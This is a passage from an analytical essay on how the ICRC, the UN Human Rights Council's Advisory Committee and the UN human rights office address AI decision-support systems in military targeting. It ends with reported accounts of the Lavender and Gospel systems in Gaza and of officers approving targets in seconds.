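| 13 | Checking other sources | Users | must; must not |
| 14 | Detention | States and detaining authorities | must; should |
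| 15 | Tactical patience | Armed forces | should consider |
| 16 | After-action review | Users | should |

Reading "must" as existing law and "should" as advice works for recommendation 13, which applies the duty to verify targets, and largely for recommendation 7, for which the ICRC cites a treaty article. It does not work for recommendation 10, where "must not" rests on the ICRC's own proposal to ban anti-personnel autonomous weapons, which states have not adopted.

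The ICRC is not entirely consistent either. In the body of the submission, it writes that detention authorities "must" keep direct contact with detainees, but in the annex it writes "should". A military lawyer therefore can't tell from the verb alone what is obligatory, and has to check which rule of IHL each recommendation is based on.

### Design, testing and legal review

In Recommendation 2, the ICRC asks developers to design user interfaces that present information coherently, without overwhelming users so much that they cannot engage with it meaningfully. Users should also be able to challenge an output, which requires them to understand how the inputs led to it, how much weight the system gave each dataset, and how current the data are.

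In the example of the man in the city, an officer who sees only a high score has nothing to question. Suppose the screen also shows that the score depends mainly on one phone, and that an analyst last confirmed its owner more than a year ago. The officer then has a reason to ask who carries the phone, and may discover that it belongs to the brother.

The two requests are in tension, because every extra explanation gives the officer more to read. Machine learning also makes explanation harder, which may be why the ICRC asks developers to maximise transparency rather than guarantee it. The ICRC does not specify what should happen after an officer challenges a nomination. An interface might send the nomination back to an analyst, or it might only record the officer's doubt and leave the target in the queue.

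Even a clear explanation is of limited use if the data are poor. In recommendations 3 and 4, the ICRC asks developers and users to choose reliable data that represent the place where the army will use the system, including how civilians there live and move, and to reduce bias linked to gender, race, ethnicity or disability. This is difficult in war because each side tries to deceive the other and keeps changing its tactics, so training data can become less useful soon after the fighting starts. Civilians change their behaviour too. For example, a family that flees its home and borrows phones along the way may look very different from the civilians in last year's data.

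In recommendation 5, on testing, the ICRC asks developers to examine the user as well as the software. They should simulate armed conflict, with an adversary who uses deception and civilians who react to events. They should also study how people are likely to interact with the system and whether it affects their ability to distinguish civilians from combatants, and they should assess and minimise risks such as automation bias. For instance, a developer might put some wrong target nominations into an exercise and count how many the officers approve, which an ordinary accuracy test would not measure. A program that is right 95% of the time may lead to worse decisions than a less accurate one if its users stop looking for mistakes.

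The ICRC wants particularly strict standards for systems that inform decisions on force, but it sets no maximum error rate and no limit on how many bad nominations users may let through. Developers also control only some of the relevant conditions. A company can test a system with rested officers who each review a few files, and the army may later give each officer hundreds. Recommendation 6 addresses part of this problem by saying that developers should retest a system if its intended use changes, if a modification alters its function or effects, or if its results in a conflict fall short of expectations. They should also tell users about the limits of earlier tests, for example that the system has been tried only in simulation. It is unclear whether a tenfold increase in nominations counts as a change of use.

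The ICRC uses stronger language in recommendation 7, on legal review. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges states to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would violate international law. According to the ICRC, AI built into a weapon falls under "means", and AI that influences how an army uses its weapons falls under "method". States must therefore review an AI-DSS if it forms part of a weapon system or of the process in which they expect to use one. Software that nominates targets for air strikes easily fits that description. For all other AI-DSS that inform decisions to use force or to detain people, states "should consider" a review, at a minimum as good practice.

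The ICRC expects these reviews to consider how users tend to behave, including automation bias, as well as whether the program does what its designers intended. A lawyer who finds that the software applies its criteria correctly would still have to ask what officers will do with the results. The ICRC also expects states to update the review whenever they use the system in a new way. An army that bought a program to find rocket launchers would have to update its review before using the program to find people.

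Article 36 binds only the states that have joined the Protocol, and lawyers disagree about whether customary law imposes the same duty on other states, including the United States and Israel. The ICRC also does not ask states to publish their reviews, so outsiders may be unable to tell whether a state considered automation bias.

### The uses the ICRC rules out

Users should ask whether to use an AI-DSS at all before deciding how to use it. In recommendation 9, the ICRC tells them to consider whether the system suits the task and context, has clear goals and has access to high-quality data. Armed forces should then use it only for tasks for which they have specifically tested and reviewed it. The ICRC adds that they may need to exclude AI-DSS from some uses altogether, but it gives only one example, nuclear command-and-control systems.

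The ICRC does not say whether nominating people for attack might be another such use, but its own arguments offer some support for thinking so. It says that AI performs better with well-defined goals and representative data, and that deception and volatility make reliable data extremely hard to obtain in war. It also argues, against anti-personnel autonomous weapons, that machines are bad at judging a person's status. This argument applies equally to a program that scores residents as likely fighters. A defender of the ICRC's restraint could answer that the human approver can supply the missing context, but only if the approver knows more than the program does.

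Recommendation 10 is the only outright prohibition that concerns conventional attacks. Under it, armies must not use an AI-DSS to generate target profiles or recommendations that "feed directly" into weapons that target human beings autonomously. The prohibition covers both general descriptions of the people to attack and recommendations to attack a particular person. Without it, an army could divide an autonomous weapon in two, describe one half, which selects the people to attack, as decision support, and claim that the other half only carries out its advice.

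The prohibition does not apply to an army in which an officer approves each nominated target, because the weapon then does not act "without further human intervention". That phrase does not specify the minimum an officer must do, so any such standard has to come from the ICRC's recommendations on how people use the systems.

### Training, cross-checking and tactical patience

In recommendation 12, the ICRC asks armed forces to train every user of an AI-DSS on that specific system. Users should learn how it produces its outputs, what it does badly and how an enemy might fool it, as well as how to recognise and counter their own automation bias. Exercises and simulations in realistic settings should continue after the initial course. This training complements the recommendation on interfaces, because a confidence score is of little use to an officer who doesn't know what it measures. Training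 can help officers question an output, but they also need time and other information to check it.

Recommendation 13 addresses the lack of other information and contains the ICRC's strictest duty for individual users. Users who draw on an AI-DSS output, especially for targeting, "must assess information from all sources reasonably available". They must not use the output as the sole basis for a legal assessment, and they need to cross-check it against these other sources. The ICRC explains that these may show that an output is wrong or incomplete, or that it does not account for the context.

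This duty is the ICRC's answer to the "human rubber stamp", who acts on the output alone. The term refers to the basis for a decision, regardless of how long it takes. An officer who studies a score for ten minutes but consults nothing else is still a rubber stamp. A quick decision may not be rubber-stamping if a full file from several sources has already persuaded the officer that the target is lawful.

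The ICRC warns that errors can spread between systems, but it does not require a second source used to check a system's output to be independent of the first. Suppose an officer checks a man's score, which is based on phone records, against a list of suspected fighters that another program compiled from the same records. If someone else now has the phone, both the score and the list will be wrong.

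It is also unclear who must do the checking. "Users" include both the people who make decisions and those who command the use of the system, so a commander might argue that an analyst has already compared the sources. Armies have always divided work this way, and the ICRC does not object to it. However, it holds that the people who plan, decide on or carry out an attack must determine whether it is lawful, so a commander would at least need to know what the analyst compared and found.

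In recommendation 15, the ICRC says armed forces "should consider" how to maintain long-standing practices such as tactical patience, which means slowing a military decision to leave time for checking and deliberation. This "may involve purposely slowing down at certain points" in planning and decision-making. For the man in the city, it could mean watching the house for another day to see who comes out with the phone.

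This is the most cautious of the recommendations about how to conduct an attack. The ICRC does not specify how long a pause should last or where it should come, and an army that considered pausing and decided against it would have met the literal request. One explanation is that circumstances vary too much for a general rule, since a pause that is harmless in one attack may let a rocket crew fire in another. Pausing also gives up some of the speed that is one of the main reasons for acquiring the software.

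### Reviews after an attack

In Recommendation 16, the ICRC asks users to review, promptly and objectively, how an AI-DSS performed in actual use. They should examine how reliable the output was in context, how people responded to it, and how the system affected civilians and the users' ability to comply with IHL. Armed forces should have a procedure for suspending a system when problems emerge, and should not use it again until it has been modified, re-tested and re-reviewed.

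To find out how people responded, an army would need records of the approvals, such as which files an officer opened and how often he rejected a nomination. If an officer approved every one of several hundred nominations, the reviewers would have good reason to investigate. They would also need reliable information about who died. An army that assumes every man killed in a strike was a fighter will find few errors even if it has made many. The ICRC assigns the reviews to the users and does not ask for an outside reviewer, so the users may end up judging their own conduct.

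Although the ICRC lists accountability among the subjects of its recommendations, none of the sixteen deals with it separately. The ICRC states in the introduction that commanders and combatants remain accountable for their legal assessments. It does not recommend how to investigate an officer who approves the system's outputs without checking them, or what to do about a superior whose orders left the officer no time to check.

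### What carried over from the case against autonomous weapons

Human judgment and responsibility are central to both the ICRC's case against autonomous weapons and its position on decision support, but the remedies differ greatly. The ICRC calls for a ban on autonomous weapons so opaque that users cannot understand, predict or explain what they do. It says that this opacity leaves users without control over the weapons' effects and makes the weapons indiscriminate by nature. For equally opaque decision aids, it asks developers to make the systems as transparent as they can and to ensure that the outputs are "sufficiently predictable and reliable" to support the user.

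The ICRC also proposes that states limit how long the autonomous weapons it would still allow can operate, the area they cover and the number of attacks they can make. It does not propose a comparable limit on how many targets a decision support system may nominate, or an officer may approve, in a day.

Treating autonomous weapons and decision support systems differently makes sense if a person reliably checks the software's output before an attack. An opaque weapon acts on its own errors, whereas an officer may catch an opaque decision support system's errors by comparing its output with other intelligence. A long list of target nominations is also harmless if somebody examines each one. But the ICRC's warnings about automation bias and rubber-stamping suggest that officers will not always make these checks. The fewer they make, the less reason there is to treat the two kinds of system so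 differently.

Tactical patience is the ICRC's most direct answer to the dignity objection that nobody deliberates on each particular death, but the ICRC recommends only that armed forces consider it. Its recommendations do not address the objection that people are reduced to data points.

The idea that people deserve attention as individuals is clearest in what the ICRC says about detention. It holds that only human authorities can properly decide whether to detain someone and for how long, and that such decisions include humanitarian considerations about the person's age, health and other circumstances. In recommendation 14 it asks the authorities to stay in direct contact with detainees, though its reasons are mostly practical, such as building trust and noticing problems early. An officer who approves an air strike never meets the target, and IHL permits attacks on enemy fighters without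 inquiring into their circumstances. This difference in law explains why the ICRC asks for less individual attention in targeting, but a supporter of the dignity objection may find it odd that a decision to kill someone requires less of it than a decision to detain them.

### The benefits the ICRC accepts

The ICRC thinks well-designed decision support can save civilians, and that careful use may help commanders obey IHL by giving them quicker and more comprehensive analysis. In cities, AI can probably help collect and combine public information about where civilians are. It can also support "weaponeering", the choice of weapon and method of attack, by helping to identify the options that would cause the least incidental harm.

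In recommendation 8, the ICRC asks states and developers to consider building systems specifically to protect civilians. Such a system might track a population's movement and alert forces to its presence, or recognise the emblems that mark protected people and buildings. A system that tracks refugees also treats them as data. The ICRC's support for such systems suggests that it does not object to processing people as data in itself, and that it is concerned with what an army then does to them and who makes that decision.

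The ICRC is more sceptical about the benefits that armies and companies have claimed so far. At the UN Security Council's debate on AI in September 2025, the Secretary-General warned members against letting "killer robots and other AI-driven weapons" seize control of warfare, according to UN News' *Security Council LIVE* (2025). Cordula Droege, the ICRC's chief legal officer, also discussed software that only advises. In the ICRC's *UN Security Council* statement, she said that promoters of new weapons had always described them as more humane. They had presented chemical weapons as more benign than artillery in the First World War, and blinding lasers as less lethal than bullets in the 1980s. In today's most technologically advanced conflicts, she said, the ICRC had seen widespread and indiscriminate devastation and no better outcomes for civilians.

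Her argument shifts the burden of proof to those who promise improvement, but it does not prove that AI-DSS cause more civilian deaths. A war can be devastating because of commanders' orders, and it might have been worse without the software. In its 2026 answers to common questions, the ICRC argues, without relying on historical comparison, that software cannot repair a targeting policy that already violates IHL and will only reproduce its effects faster and on a larger scale. If an army's rules accept an excessive number of civilian deaths for each fighter, a more accurate casualty estimate will not make the resulting strikes lawful.

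### Restatements in 2026

The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* on military AI lists decision support as one of three applications that pose significant risks, alongside autonomous weapons and cyber operations. The ICRC writes that new military technologies, including AI, often increase the risks to civilians. It still calls its sixteen recommendations preliminary. Its summary of the key measures includes testing, legal review, training, after-action reviews and the ability to challenge outputs, but omits tactical patience and the rule against relying on an output alone. In 2025 the ICRC ruled out AI decision-support systems that feed autonomous weapons aimed at people, and it now extends that prohibition to systems that feed autonomous weapons with unpredictable effects. It published a separate *Frequently asked questions* on AI decision-support systems on 8 October 2026.

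However, the ICRC still asks for new treaty law only on autonomous weapons. In a June 2026 appeal, the ICRC (2026) called on states to start negotiating a protocol on these weapons at that year's review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. In a working paper for the same process, the ICRC again recommended banning autonomous weapons that target humans directly. The ICRC's *AI will not set its own limits in warfare. States must* (2026), an October blog post, refers to AI in general in its title but demands rules for autonomous weapons.

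The review conference ended in November without a clear mandate to negotiate, which the ICRC (2026) said it regretted. Four days after that statement, ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric argued to the Security Council that, in the words of the ICRC (2026) headline, no "weapon, technology or method of war" should put hostilities beyond the limits of human control. This principle is broad enough to cover targeting software, which the ICRC already treats as part of a method of warfare when it calls for legal reviews.

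## The Human Rights Council's expert study and the UN human rights office

The UN Human Rights Council came to military technology through human rights law, while the ICRC argues mainly from the law of war. In 2022 the Council asked its Advisory Committee of independent experts for a study. The experts reported in 2025 that relying on algorithms to classify and target people can reduce human life to data. The ICRC has made this objection only against autonomous weapons. But the experts recommended meaningful human control only for autonomous weapons. The UN human rights office followed in 2026 with a report on governments' use of AI that also covers military applications.

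### Resolution 51/22

The Council requested the study in resolution 51/22, which it adopted on 7 October 2022. It did so without a vote, according to UN Geneva's *Human Rights Council Adopts Six Resolutions* (2022). Panama and Austria were the main sponsors.

The sponsors' draft, the UN Human Rights Council's *Human rights implications of new and emerging technologies in the military domain* (2022), has one paragraph on dignity. In it, the sponsors wrote that human rights derive from "the inherent dignity of the human person", stressed "in this regard" the importance of human decision-making over the use of force, and called it imperative that the human element remain central.

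The draft does not explain why dignity requires a human decision. Austria's delegate gave a reason in the debate, recorded in the UN Human Rights Council's *Summary record of the 42nd meeting* (2022). She said that algorithms cannot make ethical choices or comprehend the value of human life, so technologies that use them without human control could affect the dignity on which all human rights rest. An officer who approves targets can comprehend that value, so the delegate's argument applies to AI-assisted targeting only if the officer in practice leaves the choice to the software.

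An earlier version of the dignity paragraph referred to meaningful human control. Mexico told the Council that it would have preferred to keep the phrase, and Pakistan said it deeply regretted that some delegations opposed the concept. The change matters when officers approve targets rapidly, because glancing at a file may count as human decision-making but is hardly meaningful control.

The dignity paragraph is also part of the preamble, where UN bodies give their reasons. In the operative part, the Council only requested the study and kept the subject on its agenda. After Russia objected to the dignity paragraph and two others, the sponsors made further oral changes just before adoption. Russia withdrew its amendments but still dissociated itself from the consensus.

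The United States joined the consensus without accepting that dignity creates a legal duty. Its delegate agreed that the human element is central to the use of force, but called this "a matter of warfare rather than a legal requirement". He added that the appropriate use of automation in lawful attacks raises no particular concern about dignity. He also said that guided weapons had allowed US forces to strike with less risk to civilians. Guided weapons are a weak comparison for targeting software, because they steer towards a target that someone has already chosen.

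### Dignity in the Advisory Committee's study

The UN Human Rights Council Advisory Committee's study appeared in July 2025 as UN document A/HRC/60/63. Its Arabic edition is titled *آثار التكنولوجيات الجديدة والناشئة في المجال العسكري على حقوق الإنسان* (2025). The experts drew on 22 questionnaire replies and covered far more than AI, including brain implants for soldiers, laser weapons and biological weapons. Decision support takes up only a few of the study's 93 paragraphs.

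In paragraph 8, its main statement on dignity, the Committee warns that new military technologies could dehumanise the use of force. It argues that when armies rely on algorithms to classify and target people, they encourage a tendency to reduce human life to data. This weakens or even excludes the moral considerations in human judgment, and makes arbitrary and disproportionate force more likely. The Committee finds such dehumanisation contrary to the right to life, physical integrity, non-discrimination and human dignity.

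The Committee cites Heyns (2017) for this passage, but Heyns was writing about weapons that attack without a human decision. The Committee applies the argument to new military technologies as a whole, and notes elsewhere that not all of these are weapons. A program that scores a city's residents on how likely they are to be fighters both classifies and targets people, so the passage covers it even if an officer approves every strike.

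In paragraph 8, the Committee objects to reliance on algorithms, so it does not condemn every use of such a program. An officer who treats a score as a reason to look for other evidence relies on the algorithm less than one who treats it as the answer. The paragraph also allows for moral considerations to be weakened without being excluded. An autonomous weapon excludes them at the moment of attack, whereas rapid approval by an officer more plausibly weakens them, since the officer could still refuse. The Committee does not specify how much weakening is too much.

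The Committee's argument also depends more on results than Heyns's did, because it adds the danger of arbitrary and disproportionate force. A supporter of the software can dispute that part with evidence that the software makes strikes more accurate, but such evidence would not answer the complaint about moral judgment.

In paragraph 21, the Committee uses dignity in another sense, to mean equal worth. It accepts that AI can help people make decisions by processing huge amounts of data quickly, and that AI may do better than human reasoning in certain predefined situations, such as high-stress ones. But it warns of bias, such as a program mistaking a disabled person's assistive device for a weapon. It writes that states must respect dignity throughout the life of an AI system to guarantee that everyone counts equally.

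This second use of dignity is easier to turn into a test, because auditors can measure whether a program wrongly flags people on crutches more often than other people, but not whether it treats people as data. The test also covers the officer, who will probably pass on the program's error if he sees only a box labelled "weapon" around a blurred shape and has no time to watch the footage. However, equal treatment would not answer the objection in paragraph 8, because a program could be wrong equally often about everyone and still reduce them all to data.

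### Whether the law requires human oversight

In paragraph 19 of its study, the UN Human Rights Council Advisory Committee distinguishes AI that supports human decisions from autonomous systems. It says its chapter on AI deals with the technology as an aid under human oversight.

That description assumes what rapid approval puts in doubt. The Committee seems aware of the difficulty, since it writes in paragraph 22 that AI may limit human oversight and people's ability to exercise moral or legal judgment about its outputs. It sees the main challenge as determining whether, and how far, international law requires human oversight of targeting, detention and the use of weapons. It raises the same question about ensuring respect for human dignity.

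The ICRC is much firmer than the Committee, since it holds that existing IHL already requires humans to judge whether an attack is lawful. The Committee's caution reflects the debate among governments. It reports that even for autonomous weapons, there is agreement on the need to keep human control but no specific international rules to secure it. An army that approves targets in seconds could cite paragraph 22 as evidence that the law is unclear on this point.

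The Committee does offer a starting point for an answer by citing Article 1 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which says human beings are "endowed with reason and conscience" and should treat one another in a spirit of brotherhood. The Committee does not develop the point, but one could argue from the article that a person owes it to another to use reason and conscience before killing him. However, the drafters were not thinking of software, and soldiers have always killed enemies to whom they showed little brotherhood.

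The Committee's study is more specific about accountability, warning that opaque AI-driven targeting could make it hard to hold individuals responsible for war crimes or states responsible for violations. Having an officer approve each target solves only part of this problem, because investigators would know who approved the strike but might be unable to show that the officer knew or should have known the output was wrong. The Committee sees promise in research on explainable AI, but cautions that greater transparency can expose private data and weaknesses in a system.

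The Committee's clearest warning about speed is in its discussion of nuclear weapons. It writes that AI can work faster than people can, and may shorten decision time until effective human control becomes difficult, with serious consequences for dignity and human rights. It also warns of automation bias. Both points apply equally to an officer with a long queue of air-strike targets, but the Committee does not extend its argument about decision time to conventional targeting.

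### What the Committee recommends

The recommendations are in paragraphs 83 to 93. Most of them concern all new and emerging military technologies, which include AI decision support.

| Paragraph | What the Committee asks for | Does it reach decision support? |
|---|---|---|
| 83 | National policies, strong weapons reviews and better investigation of possible violations | Yes |
| 84 | Attention to human rights law in international negotiations | Yes, with a specific request about autonomous weapons |
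| 85 | Partnerships between states, and sharing of legal reviews | Yes |
| 86 | Consideration of binding or other effective measures against technologies that carry a significant risk of misuse or irreparable harm | Yes, if the risk is significant |
| 87 | No autonomous weapons without meaningful human control | No |
| 88 | Independent risk and human rights assessments, and suspension of high-risk technologies | Yes |
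| 89 | Cooperation that takes account of states with few resources | Yes |
| 90–91 | Safeguards, checks for bias and human rights due diligence by companies | Yes |
| 92–93 | Research and cooperation by everyone involved | Yes, in general terms |

The only recommendation that directly requires human control therefore leaves out decision support, which makes it narrower than the body of the study. In paragraph 71, the Committee calls for strict legal standards to protect dignity and meaningful human oversight whenever armies deploy new military technologies, especially where AI could lead to automation bias. The passage was already in the February 2025 draft, which Raja (2025) described in *UN*, a news report for the Third World Network, as demanding "meaningful human control". Paragraph 71 does not limit this call to autonomous weapons, and automation bias is mainly a problem where a human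 still has a decision to make.

The Committee does not explain why it narrowed the demand. It may have wanted to match the wording used in the talks on autonomous weapons, where the phrase is familiar and many states support it. It may also have thought that decision support leaves humans in control by definition, though that would be hard to reconcile with paragraph 22.

Paragraph 88 may be the most demanding for an army that practises rapid approval. The Committee asks states to assess the risks and human rights effects of every type of new military technology. It wants the work led by independent bodies such as national human rights institutions (the commissions or ombudsmen that many states set up to monitor their own conduct). States should then act on the findings, suspending the technology if necessary.

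This differs from the ICRC's proposal for reviews after an attack, which a system's users would carry out themselves. An outside assessor has less reason to protect the officers or the programme. In the case of the man whose phone now belongs to his brother, an assessor could ask how often analysts confirm who carries a phone and how many names each officer approves in an hour. If the answers showed the human check rarely caught errors, the assessor could recommend suspension. But the Committee does not list such questions, so an assessment that looked only at privacy and data quality might satisfy its wording without detecting that the human check was weak.

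Human rights commissions would have difficulty getting access to targeting software because armies keep it secret, partly to prevent enemies from learning how to deceive it. Few commissions have staff who can evaluate it. The Committee acknowledges that companies face a similar difficulty. Where defence secrecy limits the testing of severe risks, it asks them to coordinate with national authorities before they release a product, although those authorities may be the same ones that want to use it.

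Under paragraph 86, states only have to consider stricter measures, including a ban. The Committee's examples are mass surveillance that violates privacy and technologies that threaten people's bodily and mental integrity, such as neurotechnology in coercive settings. Software that nominates targets often depends on mass surveillance. A state could therefore restrict such software because of how it collects data, without deciding whether the state's own officers approve targets too quickly.

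### The human rights office on due diligence

The UN human rights office (OHCHR) published its report on AI and the duties of states on 18 June 2026, for the Council's 62nd session. It covers human rights due diligence, which means identifying, preventing and reducing risks to human rights and accounting for how they are handled. The office wants states to do this continuously, from a system's design to its use, according to *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*, a summary by CADE, a civil society project on digital policy.

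The office includes national security and military contexts among the areas where automated or AI-assisted decisions can affect people's rights, in some cases their life and physical integrity. The duty of due diligence therefore applies whether the software decides or only advises, so an army cannot escape it by adding an officer who approves the output. The distinction between deciding and advising does limit the Advisory Committee's recommendation on human control.

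CADE reports that the office recommends human rights impact assessments, independent audits and monitoring of systems in real-world use. Monitoring is especially relevant to rapid approval, because a laboratory test shows how officers behave when they have a few files and plenty of time. An auditor who followed the system during a war could see what happens when the same number of officers must review more nominations.

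The office's strongest request is that states prohibit or refrain from deploying systems whose risks they cannot effectively mitigate. This follows the precautionary principle, under which a state should not wait for proof of harm. Another summary, the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*, lists military applications among the high-risk contexts in which the office wants states to apply the principle.

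Applied to targeting, this could rule out rapid approval. Armies usually present the human approver as the safeguard against the software's mistakes. If officers have too little time to find those mistakes, the safeguard does not work, and the army would have to slow the approvals, find another safeguard or stop using the system. But a government would normally judge for itself whether it had reduced the risk enough, and it could cite a low reported error rate.

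Some of the office's other proposals suit welfare agencies better than armies. They include public registers of the AI systems that public bodies use, a right to contest AI-assisted decisions, and access to human review. A family that loses a benefit can appeal, but a man on a secret target list does not know there is a decision to contest, and his relatives find out only after he is dead. Human review can help him only if it happens before the strike, and its value again depends on how carefully the approver works. Relatives could still seek an investigation afterwards, and published impact assessments might help them show what the army knew about the system's errors.

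Campaigners have called for limits that address rapid approval more directly. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) proposed a moratorium until states met a list of conditions. States would have to keep all systems used in military operations under meaningful human control, with a speed and scale "within the cognitive capacities of users". They would also have to ensure that decisions about life and death are not "de facto automated", as they are when officers formally approve targets but hardly ever examine them. Human Rights Watch thus extended meaningful human control to decision support, which the Advisory Committee did not do in its recommendations. The organisation's demands have no official authority, and a state would still need research on how many decisions an officer can make well in an hour.

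### Whether the Council should discuss military technology

Several governments thought the Council should not have taken up the subject. An Indian delegate called it "extraneous to the mandate of the Human Rights Council" in *General Comments by India on Consideration of the Resolution* (Permanent Mission of India, Geneva, 2022). India wanted to leave it to the government experts who discuss lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Russia saw it as a disarmament issue that the Council had neither the mandate nor the competence to address. The United Kingdom and Poland feared the Council would interfere with the experts' work, though both joined the consensus.

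India repeated its objection in September 2025, when the Council discussed the finished study. Its delegate argued that international humanitarian law, "not human rights law", governs the military use of these technologies (Permanent Mission of India, Geneva, *Statement by India under Agenda Item 5*, 2025). He said specialised forums are better suited to the task because this law balances humanitarian needs against military necessity.

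The objection that the Council is the wrong forum is weak for decision-support systems. India would leave the matter to experts whose mandate covers lethal autonomous weapons, and a system in which an officer approves each target is not such a weapon. The Advisory Committee also noted that human rights were still largely absent from these experts' discussions. Paraguay had told the Council in 2022 that the Council's mandate covers all human rights, including the right to life, and that a special rapporteur had urged it to deal with lethal autonomous weapons as early as 2014.

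States have since gained another place to discuss military AI beyond autonomous weapons. In June 2026 the UN held an informal exchange on military AI, set up by the General Assembly and open to all member states. Opinio Juris' *Human Rights in the Shadow of Military Exceptionalism* (2026), a post on an international law blog, calls autonomous weapons a narrow subset of military AI and welcomes the attempt to discuss more than those weapons. A government that objects to using the Human Rights Council can now propose the General Assembly instead, where states can also discuss decision support.

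India's claim about the law is more serious, because it could make much of the Council's work irrelevant to war. The Advisory Committee rejects the claim and says that human rights law applies in both peace and armed conflict. The campaign group Privacy International told states the same at the June exchange, in its *Statement for Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), and added that human rights law applies to the development and use of military AI. Shany also treats human rights law and humanitarian law as the two main bodies of law that regulate armed conflict.

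The International Court of Justice took a position between the two in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, holding that the right to life continues to apply in war but that the law of armed conflict determines which killings are arbitrary. The United States relied on the second point in 2022, when it described humanitarian law as *lex specialis*, the specialised law that applies in place of more general rules. The Geneva Academy takes a similar view of autonomous weapons, saying that human rights requirements apply in armed conflict except where humanitarian law displaces them.

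This answers India but supports the dignity objection less than its proponents might hope. Human rights law normally requires the authorities to justify force against each individual. The Geneva Academy concludes that this leaves extremely little room for autonomous weapons under human rights law, whereas humanitarian law permits some attacks on whole categories of people, such as enemy fighters. If that permission displaces the stricter rule in war, an officer only has to verify that each person on his list is a fighter, without finding an individual reason to kill them.

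Humanitarian law does not so easily displace the duties that apply before and after an attack. States can assess a system before buying it, check it for discrimination and investigate suspicious deaths without giving up any military advantage that the law of war protects. The recommendations in paragraph 88 and most of OHCHR's requests concern duties of this kind.

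## UN experts on AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and later conflicts

In April 2024, journalists reported that the Israeli army had used software to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza for attack, and that an officer had spent about 20 seconds approving each target. Until then, UN experts had mostly discussed machine-driven killing as a future danger. In response to the reports, they mainly condemned the civilian deaths and the destruction of homes, and said much less about whether the army's method of choosing targets had wronged the people targeted.

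### How the software reportedly chose targets

*‘Lavender’*, a 2024 investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham for the linked Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and used AI to generate targets. The officers described a system called Lavender, which marked people, and another called "Where's Daddy?", which tracked those people and alerted the army when they entered their family homes. The outlets had already reported on a third system, Gospel, which marks buildings.

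According to the officers, Lavender drew on surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It gave almost everyone a rating from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be active in the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. The army had given it data about known members, which it used to find people who resembled them. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, describes a similar machine. Its examples of suspicious features include belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant and frequently changing phones or addresses, which civilians fleeing bombing also do.

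Human Rights Watch (2024) examined a lecture by the unit's head of AI and concluded that the tool described in it was either Lavender or a closely related one. The tool used "positive unlabelled learning", in which programmers give the software examples of the people they are looking for, together with a large population whose status nobody has confirmed. The software therefore has no confirmed civilians to learn from. Human Rights Watch argued that the method depends heavily on guesswork when applied to a whole population.

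Lavender's training data may also have been flawed. A source who had worked with the system's data scientists told Abraham that they used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the data. Software trained on such people will tend to select others who communicate as they do, many of them civilians. An officer who sees only the final rating cannot detect this error.

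Officers also changed the cut-off rating for attacks. A senior officer, whom Abraham calls B., said that Lavender marked 37,000 people at its peak, but that the number changed with the definition of a Hamas operative. When the army defined the term broadly, the system began to mark police officers and civil defence workers. B. said that superiors shouted for more targets, and that on days with too few, the army attacked people with lower ratings. If so, the evidence the army required to attack a person depended partly on how many other targets it had.

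Gospel worked on a similar scale. A former intelligence officer called it "a mass assassination factory" in the earlier +972 investigation, as quoted by The Conversation. According to Human Rights Watch, Gospel's reported targets include tunnels, the family homes of suspected militants, and "power targets", which are civilian buildings that the army attacks to shock the population into pressuring Hamas.

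### What the approving officers checked

In earlier wars, Abraham's sources said, an officer who wanted to kill someone at home had to gather evidence that the person was a senior militant and find out where they lived and when they were home. After Hamas-led militants killed about 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023, the army expanded this category of target from senior militants to every member of Hamas's military wing. Its analysts could investigate a few dozen commanders by hand, but not tens of thousands of junior members.

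About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff reportedly checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's selections and found 90 per cent of them accurate. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without looking at the underlying intelligence or asking why the software had chosen someone.

B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, approved dozens a day, and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". He checked only whether the target was a man, which he could usually tell from a voice. The army assumed that the armed groups had no women in their ranks, so a woman on the list was probably a mistake.

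The check could not show whether a target was the wrong man. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a militant had given his phone to his son, his older brother or another man, and the army then bombed that man at home with his family. In the hypothetical case of the man in the city whose phone now belongs to his brother, both brothers would have passed the check.

The officers also had to consider how many civilians a strike might kill. Two sources said the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, and on several occasions more than 100 for a senior commander. B. said the allowance for junior militants fell to five after the first week and later rose again. According to the sources, the army applied these allowances without weighing the military advantage of killing each man. The proportionality rule requires commanders to weigh that advantage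 against civilian harm for each attack, and a fixed allowance largely replaces that judgment. Commanders could impose the same allowance even on officers who had no software and plenty of time.

The estimates of civilian presence were also doubtful. B. said that in the first week, officers did not really count the people in a house because they could not tell who was at home. Human Rights Watch found data that the army had apparently published online by mistake. The data divided Gaza into 620 blocks and used population figures consistent with a ten-year-old census. They resembled data from a system that tracked more than a million phones to monitor evacuation. Such a system could show an area as empty because its residents had no electricity to charge their phones.

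The army could also attack someone long after approving him as a target. Officers loaded hundreds of names into the tracking software and waited for alerts. One source said he had added about 1,200 people on his own initiative because the pace of attacks had slowed, and that in retrospect he thought this was a serious decision. Abraham reported that on several occasions the army bombed a house when the target was not inside, because nobody had verified his location in real time.

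Two of the officers defended the system. One said there was no time in war to investigate every junior militant, so the army had to accept some errors. But the officers also said that the army preferred to attack these men at home because they were easier to find there, a reason that does not depend on an imminent threat. B. trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. "The machine did it coldly," he said. "And that made it easier." Heyns had also seen the absence of revenge as an advantage. But he valued the chance that a human attacker will relent, and a procedure that makes killing easier for the person approving it presumably reduces that chance.

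### Israel's reply and the strength of the evidence

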